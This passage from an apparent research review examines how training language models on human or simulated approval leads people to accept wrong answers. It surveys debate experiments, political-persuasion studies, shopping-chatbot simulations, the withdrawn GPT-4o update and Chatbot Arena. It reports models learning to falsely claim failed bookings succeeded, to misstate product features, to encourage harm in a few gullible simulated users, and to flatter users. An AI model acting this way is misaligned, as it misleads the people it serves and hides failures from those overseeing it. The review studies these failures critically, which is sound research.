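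Training raised the debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. It also raised the consultant's success rate from 36% to about 50%, but in that case the judge became no more accurate.

The consultant's figures also reveal what happened to wrong answers. When exactly half of the assigned answers are wrong,

false positive rate = approval rate − judge accuracy + 50 points

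Approval rose by about 14 points and accuracy stayed the same, so the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 14 points for wrong answers and by about the same for right ones. The consultant had learned to be more convincing whether it was arguing for a right answer or a wrong one.

An opponent changes which tactics pay off. Suppose that the judge's impression of an argument is the sum of its evidence, e, and its style, s. A consultant who improves s becomes more convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. In a debate, the judge compares the two sides:

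(e_right + s) − (e_wrong + s) = e_right − e_wrong

If both debaters have learned the same style, it gives neither an advantage. The main way to win is then to present better evidence, and a story usually contains more evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one.

The changes in the models largely fit this account. After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, although that drop varied so much that it was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks that exploit the training judge, some of which might not work on people.

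Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much the judge gains merely from hearing both sides. They gave it the consultants' speeches in different combinations:

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from judges seeing an argument for each answer. Letting the sides reply to each other added little, since verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave only one speech. The side-by-side comparisons in ordinary RLHF may therefore help raters reject wrong answers when the two responses disagree, but they don't help when both responses make the same mistake.

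The cancellation also fails if a tactic helps only the wrong side. Inventing a quotation, for example, is more useful to a debater whose answer has no support in the text. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, their model judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. According to Arnesen and colleagues, several earlier studies with human debaters found no benefit from debate, and later work with models confirmed the benefit for reading comprehension but not for other kinds of task. An opponent seems to help most when the judge can check each side's evidence.

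### Models tuned to change people's minds

The largest experiments in this area used people's reactions as the target. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with language models that each had to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their views afterwards with those of a control group.

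For some of the models, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a participant's belief. The chatbot then generated at least 12 replies each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the average shift in attitude for open models. The shift for a small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

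Much of the persuasion came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Prompting the model to provide information shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. No other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals, produced as large a gain. The reward model also favoured replies with more factual claims, without explicit instruction to do so.

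The researchers and their fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims and found that methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the same pattern across models. David Rand, one of the senior authors, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". The number of false claims must have risen even faster than their share. With the information prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. If its accuracy also fell, participants read over two and a half times as many false claims.

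This is strong evidence that optimising for a human response can reduce accuracy, because the reward model was trained on changes in real people's beliefs. But these experiments measured people's attitudes, not their judgements of whether answers were correct. There is no correct answer to check a political position against, and a participant who moved towards one may have believed the true claims and doubted the false ones. The models were also told to persuade, as consultants are, so their behaviour is closer to intended sophistry than to what an assistant might learn unintentionally.

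*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The study again measured changes in attitude, so it doesn't show how often people accept wrong answers.

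The table sets out what each kind of optimisation did. In consultancy and debate the researchers assigned the answers, so correctness could not change.

| What the optimisation rewarded | Who judged | Correctness | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers in mathematics | People, 45 seconds each | Rose | Unclear; errors of both kinds nearly doubled in total |
| Correct solutions that convinced a small verifier | People, 45 seconds each | Rose about half as much | Unclear; overall accuracy matched that on the starting model |
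| Wrong solutions that convinced a small verifier | Ten people in a flawed pilot | Fell by design | Probably rose |
| Convincing translations that kept a solver's answer | A small model | Same as the solver's | Not tested with people |
| Persuasive consultants, by selection | GPT-4-Turbo | Assigned | Rose |
| Persuasive debaters, by selection | GPT-4-Turbo, with a small human check | Assigned | Fell |
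| Winning as a consultant, by training | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Assigned | Rose by about 14 points |
| Winning as a debater, by training | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | Assigned | Fell by about 4 points |
| Predicted change in political belief | People reporting their attitudes | Factual accuracy fell | Not measured |

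## Training on users' approval, in simulation and in deployed chatbots

Most participants in the experiments so far had a task, usually to decide whether an answer was right. Chatbot users are not asked to check a reply before rating it, and they may press the thumbs-up button because it solved their problem, was friendly or told them what they had hoped to hear. Developers still have good reasons to train on these ratings, which are free and come from the people the product is for.

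### How user feedback differs from annotator feedback

Users know what they wanted, which gives them an advantage over annotators such as the InstructGPT contractors. But they often rate a reply before acting on it. A traveller can approve of a booking confirmation, then discover at the airport that no booking exists. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applies to a single reply, so the user sees no alternative that might expose a mistake.

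When users rate a chatbot, their messages can also show the policy how trusting or how troubled they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a policy normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its output. Unless annotators chat with the model themselves, it can therefore use only tactics that work on annotators on average.

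A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that a fraction q of raters prefer a harmful reply and rate it g points higher than a good one, while everyone else rates it l points lower. If the policy can't tell the raters apart, the harmful reply pays only when

q · g > (1 − q) · l

If g and l are equal and the policy can't tell raters apart, the harmful reply gets more reward only if more than half of all raters prefer it. If the policy can identify the raters who prefer the harmful reply, it gets the most reward by giving it to them and giving everyone else the good one, however small q is.

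### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in simulation. They started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled the best-rated ones good and the worst-rated ones bad, and trained the model on those labels.

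The first experiments were based on the assumption that every user would reward harmful behaviour, and the model learned to behave that way within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering.

A booking task comes closest to showing people accepting a wrong answer. The model had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model would claim that the booking had succeeded, try to talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book. This closely resembles Lang and colleagues' agent that keeps error messages out of the log, with a customer in place of the rater.

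The researchers then made only some users susceptible. In conversations modelled on therapy, background notes described the susceptible users as gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to encourage those users and to treat the others appropriately. It did so even when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

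Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data to prevent the harm, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking.

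These results show what training does with such ratings but not how often real users give them, because the researchers prompted the simulated users to reward harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, citing cost and ethics. They argue that paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, so Wen and colleagues' results with real people are probably a conservative estimate. That argument relied on the question-answering results as well as the code results, and the failed replication has since weakened it.

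### A shop assistant trained to satisfy customers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a more ordinary conflict between approval and truth. A customer has to choose among three products, such as televisions, and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, and the customer has to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and picked the more satisfying of two conversations before finding out whether the purchase was good. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons.

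They then measured the customer's satisfaction and the true utility of the purchase. Utility was −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the customer bought a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. A Llama 2 model trained with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases have a utility below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought a product that didn't meet their requirement.

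In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the trained models had told customers. They created three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the chatbot's list showed the cheapest product as having the required feature, showed it as lacking the feature, or omitted that information. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature.

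| Chatbot's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged over the three versions, the share of claims that matched the chatbot's information fell from 71% to 44%. The model had this information in its prompt, so the drop was not due to the questions being too hard. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features suggested that it had not become confused about the facts, but its statements to customers depended less on them than before.

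In the earlier example of polished answers, a right answer always earned more reward than a wrong one. When training rewards users' immediate satisfaction, a false answer can earn more, even if the policy has the true one. For example, a customer would be disappointed to hear that the cheapest television lacks 8K resolution, but if told that it has 8K, they would be pleased until it arrived.

*Machine Bullshit* is best known for its figures on satisfaction and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top rating of 5, which Liang and colleagues describe as "a 48% increase from the baseline". Their sentence can be read in two ways. If the increase is relative, the share rose from about 54%; if it is in percentage points, it rose from about 32%. The same uncertainty applies to the increases they report for four kinds of misleading language:

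- *Paltering*, or using true statements to mislead: 57.8%
- *Unverified claims*: 55.6%
- *Empty rhetoric*: 39.8%
- *Weasel words*, or vague qualifiers: 26.8%

The satisfaction ratings almost certainly came from a language model. Liang and colleagues attribute them to an "evaluator" without defining the term, but they took the trained models from their earlier shopping experiment, in which Llama 3.1 played the customers.

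Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. The researchers checked its labels against the judgements of 1,200 people, who agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance. The labels matched the majority judgement 90% of the time for unverified claims but only 70% of the time for paltering, which is misleading people with selective truths. The increase in paltering is therefore less certain than the increase in false claims about products, which the researchers could check against the product lists.

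One of their examples shows how the two can go together. A customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before RLHF, the model correctly recommended one for $302. Afterwards, it recommended one for $268 that it said "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and bagless design. The list didn't give the $268 vacuum's filter type.

In these simulations, customers accepted wrong answers and acted on them. But they had no way to check the answers, unlike Wen and colleagues' readers, who had the passage in front of them. The result concerns trust in a source that knows more than the user, and provides little evidence about how well people spot errors.

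### Asking again after the purchase

A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot has just influenced. Liang and colleagues proposed to avoid this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model simulates the purchase and its result, and the rater sees the result before giving feedback. The simulated result depends on the product and not on the chatbot's claims about it, so a false claim that leads to a bad purchase no longer raises the rating.

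With PPO and Llama 2, this raised average utility from −0.71 to 0.18 and lowered satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41. When the small Llama 2 model simulated the results itself, less accurately than Llama 3.1, utility was still 0.12. The researchers also prove that, under a standard model of how people choose, feedback gets exponentially closer to the ideal as the rater sees further ahead.

In a test with 200 people, they then compared two versions of Llama 3, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback in hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

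| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. For the model trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

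Liang and colleagues don't report how many people bought an unsuitable product, but their averages and standard deviations set limits on the number. If w is the share of unsuitable purchases, then

w ≥ (average of squared utility − average utility) / 2

because every unsuitable purchase adds 1 to the squares and subtracts 1 from the total, while a suitable one adds at least as much to the total as to the squares. With a standard deviation of 0.87, the average square for the first model is 0.87² + 0.16² = 0.78, so w is at least (0.78 + 0.16) / 2, or 47%. A similar calculation for the other model gives at most about 15%. This is good evidence that real people act on more wrong answers from a model trained for immediate approval than from one trained on feedback in hindsight.

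The study can't show that training on immediate approval made the model worse, because no participants used the untrained version. Only the simulations include that comparison. The participants also didn't supply the ratings used for training. In a separate check, the simulated customers preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios tested, but with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 75%. Participants might also have been more suspicious if they had been spending their own money.

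Feedback given in hindsight corrects only the mistakes that the result reveals. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The list included suitable ones for $950 and $770, but the model told the customer that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, since its racks were adjustable.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

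OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model handled memory and more recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had probably amplified the problem. In its initial statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

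Several checks before release failed to stop the update. It generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users'. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on these ratings whether or not it has improved in other ways.

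The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Users noticed the model's excessive flattery within days of the update reaching everyone, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) recounts. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

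This fault was easy to notice. Flattery appears in the wording of a reply, so people can recognise it without knowing the right answer. It also appeared in many kinds of conversations at once, in a product that had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. None of this applies to a false statistic or a subtle bug, since the person who receives it may never find out and other users see different replies. The quick reversal is therefore weak evidence that errors people don't notice would be corrected.

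The episode is evidence that users preferred a more agreeable model, at least for a short time. Some of the model's replies must have been wrong because they agreed with a mistaken user, but nobody has reported how many. OpenAI published no error counts from before and after the update, so the episode isn't evidence that users accepted more wrong answers.

The cause is also uncertain. If OpenAI assigned users to the A/B tests at random, as is usual, the tests could show that the update as a whole changed how people reacted, but not which part of the training made the model sycophantic, because all the changes arrived together. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and compare the two models' behaviour. Its account mentions no such comparison, and its cautious wording ("may have played a part", "likely amplifying") is appropriate.

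OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### Winning votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by its visitors' votes. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to please these voters even if they never use the votes as a training reward.

Chatbot Arena users vote partly on style. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. They estimated the effect of length and of formatting such as headings and lists, then ranked the models again with that effect removed. The order changed, and they concluded that style had a strong effect. LMArena, the site's operator, observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models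 seemed more emotionally expressive, and extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

These analyses use votes on whatever replies the models wrote, so a longer answer may win because people like length or because it includes a step that the shorter one left out. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, acknowledges this problem for tone, since positive replies may also tend to be better. To separate the effect of style from that of content, researchers would have to show voters the same content in different styles. A change in the ranking also doesn't show what developers intended, since a company may have made its model's answers longer for reasons unrelated to the Arena.

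There is more direct evidence that companies selected models for their Arena scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few providers could test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. If the versions also differ in style, choosing the highest score works like best-of-n sampling, except that it selects a whole model and real people do the judging.

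The same study found that training on Arena data can raise performance on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the Arena's prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. The study attributes such gains to overfitting to the Arena rather than to general quality. The overfitting could involve style, but a model might also have learned more about the topics that Arena visitors ask about.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes these findings to mean that preference rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical questions. That goes too far if it means votes don't reflect ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a draft study that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and for 71% in coding. Other qualities account for a large share, but much of what users value seems to be competence.

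Arena votes can't show how often people accept wrong answers, because they record which reply a visitor preferred, with no gold label to check it against. A visitor who picks the longer of two correct answers hasn't made a mistake. But presentation can outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The closest link between Arena votes and accepted errors is Wen and colleagues' experiment with a reward model trained on those votes, although its training setup was faulty.

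## Which wrong answers people accept

Other researchers have tested the premise that raters' mistakes are systematic by asking people to judge answers that the researchers had checked for errors. Their studies have the gold labels that Arena votes lack. The researchers did not train a model on the judgments.

### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things such as make sloe gin. The models had hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, except in a baseline set. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked each answer for seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes.

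The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | False positive rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

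The last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. If some were false alarms, they missed even more. The crowdworkers also ranked the three tones in the reverse of the correct order, reporting the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward based on these verdicts would be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because a model could raise it by sounding surer while making more mistakes.

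The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious tone and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They used the majority verdict of several crowdworkers on each answer, so an error that only one person noticed was not counted. Still, the crowdworkers' own figures, which cover many more answers, show that people report fewer errors when a model sounds confident.

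Complicated language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in both simple and technical answers. They reported errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those full of technical terms, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the swap had not made its facts any worse. Their overall impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged its facts. An assertive tone may work the same way, by improving the overall impression and so making an answer seem more accurate.

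Ordinary ratings may be even less sensitive to factual errors. A separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Part of that difference may come from the error labels, though, because crowdworkers can easily spot a refusal but missed most factual errors. Missing so many makes factual errors appear to affect the scores less than they do.

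### Answers that agree with a mistake

Agreement with the user may also bias evaluators. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and how closely they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a person preferred a response.

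No feature of a response changed the probability that raters preferred it by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters favoured truthful responses. Matching the user's beliefs also consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. But a response that matches a user's beliefs is often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a mistake.

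*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines whether agreement was warranted. In three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena's, the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. Raters often preferred agreement most strongly where it was appropriate. Their bias toward agreement therefore looks weaker and less consistent than their bias toward assertiveness, although a small average can hide some topics on which raters reward flattery.

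Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer replies that agree with a user's misconception. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that carrots improve night vision, and for each one, showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply agreed with the user, and the other explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

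This was a severe test. To produce the agreeing replies, the researchers told a model to "deceive and fool humans" with subtle arguments, drew 4,096 replies for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. An assistant would not normally write such replies. The researchers describe no such selection for the corrections. So the experiment shows how people respond to skilled, deliberate deception, which is closer to intended sophistry than to unintended sophistry.

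It also provides little evidence about flattery. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so nobody was telling them what they wanted to hear. They had to decide which of two well-written arguments was right, often on a subject they didn't know.

The effect of difficulty is ambiguous too. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by difficulty, using the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The hardest group includes plain errors, such as the claim that a probability density can never exceed one, but also the claim that diets have got worse because of junk food, which many informed people would defend. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. If those are concentrated in the hardest group, some of the raters' apparent mistakes there were reasonable judgments.

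The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the deceptive reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, but the bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", so the deceptive reply may have scored higher only because it gave an explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake are a fairer comparison. The reward model usually scored these above the deceptive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the deceptive reply higher 45% of the time.

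### Programmers who could run the code

Crowdworkers are easy to fool when they judge unfamiliar facts in a few minutes. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) gave people a better chance of spotting errors. The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

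Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, then judged answers to up to eight of these questions. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format and in random order. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but they weren't allowed to look up the original answers. All twelve tested code from at least one answer.

They still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. This is a false positive rate for ordinary mistakes, since nobody had told ChatGPT to deceive anyone. It is also imprecise. The programmers judged 56 pairs of answers in total, and ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so the rate probably rests on about 35 judgements of wrong answers. (The published figure, 39.34%, is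 not a whole number of judgements out of 56 or fewer, so it must be some kind of average or include other verdicts.)

Kabir and colleagues also report that the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and that 77% of those answers were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on 62.5% of the questions in the study, so most of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong even if they had ignored correctness when choosing. With so few choices, the difference between 62.5% and 77% could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence that the programmers were drawn to errors.

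### Expertise, time and pay

Six of the twelve programmers blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how well people knew a topic and whether they overlooked an error. In a study this small, only a very strong link would have been significant, so expertise may well help people notice errors.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes what ten specialists noticed in AI answers to scholarly questions. All ten pointed out some kind of incorrect answer without prompting. Giving them a list of error types did not lead them to recognise notably more, probably because they had already mentioned so many. However, a count of the errors they mentioned doesn't show how many they missed. Tangential background made their work harder because it could obscure the central mistake.

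The effect of time is harder to assess because Hosking, Sharma, Kabir and their colleagues did not vary it. Hosking's crowdworkers received £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. That is hardly enough time to look up every claim. Kabir's programmers got through about five questions in 20 minutes, which gave them about four minutes to read each question, judge two answers and fill in the ratings. However, they set this pace themselves, since the researchers had told them to aim for quality and that they didn't have to finish.

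None of the three groups compared different forms of payment. Hosking and colleagues paid a flat fee per pair, which rewards speed. They suggest that trained annotators with better incentives might reduce the bias, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, and their evaluators still accepted many wrong answers, so indifference cannot be the whole explanation. Their study does not show how much the bonus helped.

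More recent work suggests that people still judge answers by appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes. This fits what the programmers in Kabir's study said about ChatGPT two years earlier. These findings don't show whether people now miss a larger or smaller share of errors, since that would require the same measurement on answers from old and current models.

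### Later models that refuse less often

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared earlier and later models. They studied 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. All of these models are now old; the newest, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, came out in 2023. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and the researchers classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

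Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, often giving a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none. People who checked the outputs frequently missed errors on difficult questions.

It is not entirely clear how often people accept wrong answers. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that people typically took between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers for right ones. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often, among responses that were not avoidant, people believed a wrong output to be correct. That could mean a share of all non-avoidant responses, right and wrong, in which case people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than Engadget reports.

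Whatever the denominator, the range alone doesn't show that later models' mistakes are more convincing. People can accept more wrong answers simply because a model answers more questions. Suppose that people always accept 20% of wrong answers, and that two models each receive 100 questions:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 50 |
| Avoided | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | 30 | 45 |
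| Wrong and accepted | 6 | 9 |

The accepted-error share rises from 6% to 9%, although no single mistake has become harder to spot. The mistakes may also be on different questions. A model that now attempts difficult questions will make errors that would be hard to catch however they were written. Zhou and colleagues also apply the word "avoidant" to text that merely fails to answer the question, so an avoidant response is not always a cautious one. If an early model rambles without answering and a later model answers, the later model may just be following instructions better.

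The comparison also cannot show that human feedback caused a change. OpenAI's original GPT-3 models had no instruction training, and their successors added human demonstrations, then RLHF, then safety training and moderation. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. The BLOOM models received no human feedback. Their instruction-trained versions learned from a mixture of existing tasks, yet Zhou and colleagues put them in the same category as chat models trained with RLHF.

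The best-controlled comparison in the set is between three Llama 2 models and their chat versions. The models in each pair have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining data, so these can't explain differences within a pair. But Meta made the chat versions with both RLHF and several kinds of safety training, which can change how often a model refuses. Isolating the effect of ratings would require another version trained the same way but without the ratings.

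Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still trying to answer questions beyond their ability. They call these examples anecdotal, and the examples don't show how often people believed the answers.

### Whether training uses these biases

Raters' bias toward assertive answers could lead training to make models more assertive, but the bias alone doesn't show that this has happened. Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing a Llama 2 chat model with Cohere's Command model. At the same quality score, people rated Llama 2 as more assertive. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised its assertiveness more than its quality.

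They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The two models came from different companies, and the version of Command tested was four times as large as the other model. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores, though without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Both models had therefore learned from people's preferences, so the comparison is between the companies' ways of using them.

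Sharma and colleagues came closer because they followed a model through its training. Two kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning: praising work that the user liked, and repeating the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, and the reward model was trained on AI judgements as well as human ones. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced the tendency to repeat mistakes, so optimising for its reward did not always increase sycophancy.

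The reward model often chose a convincing falsehood when a reply correcting the user's misconception was available. When it selected from 4,096 replies by the model that had been told to deceive, its choice failed to correct the user on about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have failed on only about 25%, presumably because none of the replies in those cases was truthful.

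These results show how often a model agrees with a mistake, but not how often people believe it. To test whether the two are linked, researchers could collect one model's wrong answers from before and after training on human ratings, then have people judge them both as written and rewritten in the same neutral tone. If people accepted more of the answers from after training, but only in their original wording, the increase would be due to the model's style.

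## Bugs that human reviewers miss and AI critics find

An AI critic may point out an error that a person checking the same output overlooked. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this idea at OpenAI to help people judge summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The researchers fine-tuned models on human-written examples, without reinforcement learning, so that the same model could both write summaries and point out flaws in them. One summary placed a story about a king named Minecraft Steve in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

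Labellers who could see the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from those critiques. Nobody knows how many flaws the summaries contained, so this figure doesn't show what share people miss. In a test with misleading summaries, which people had written with a particular flaw in mind, labellers with critiques found that flaw 50% more often. Even if they found it every time, labellers without critiques found it only two thirds of the time, so people working alone missed at least a third of these flaws.

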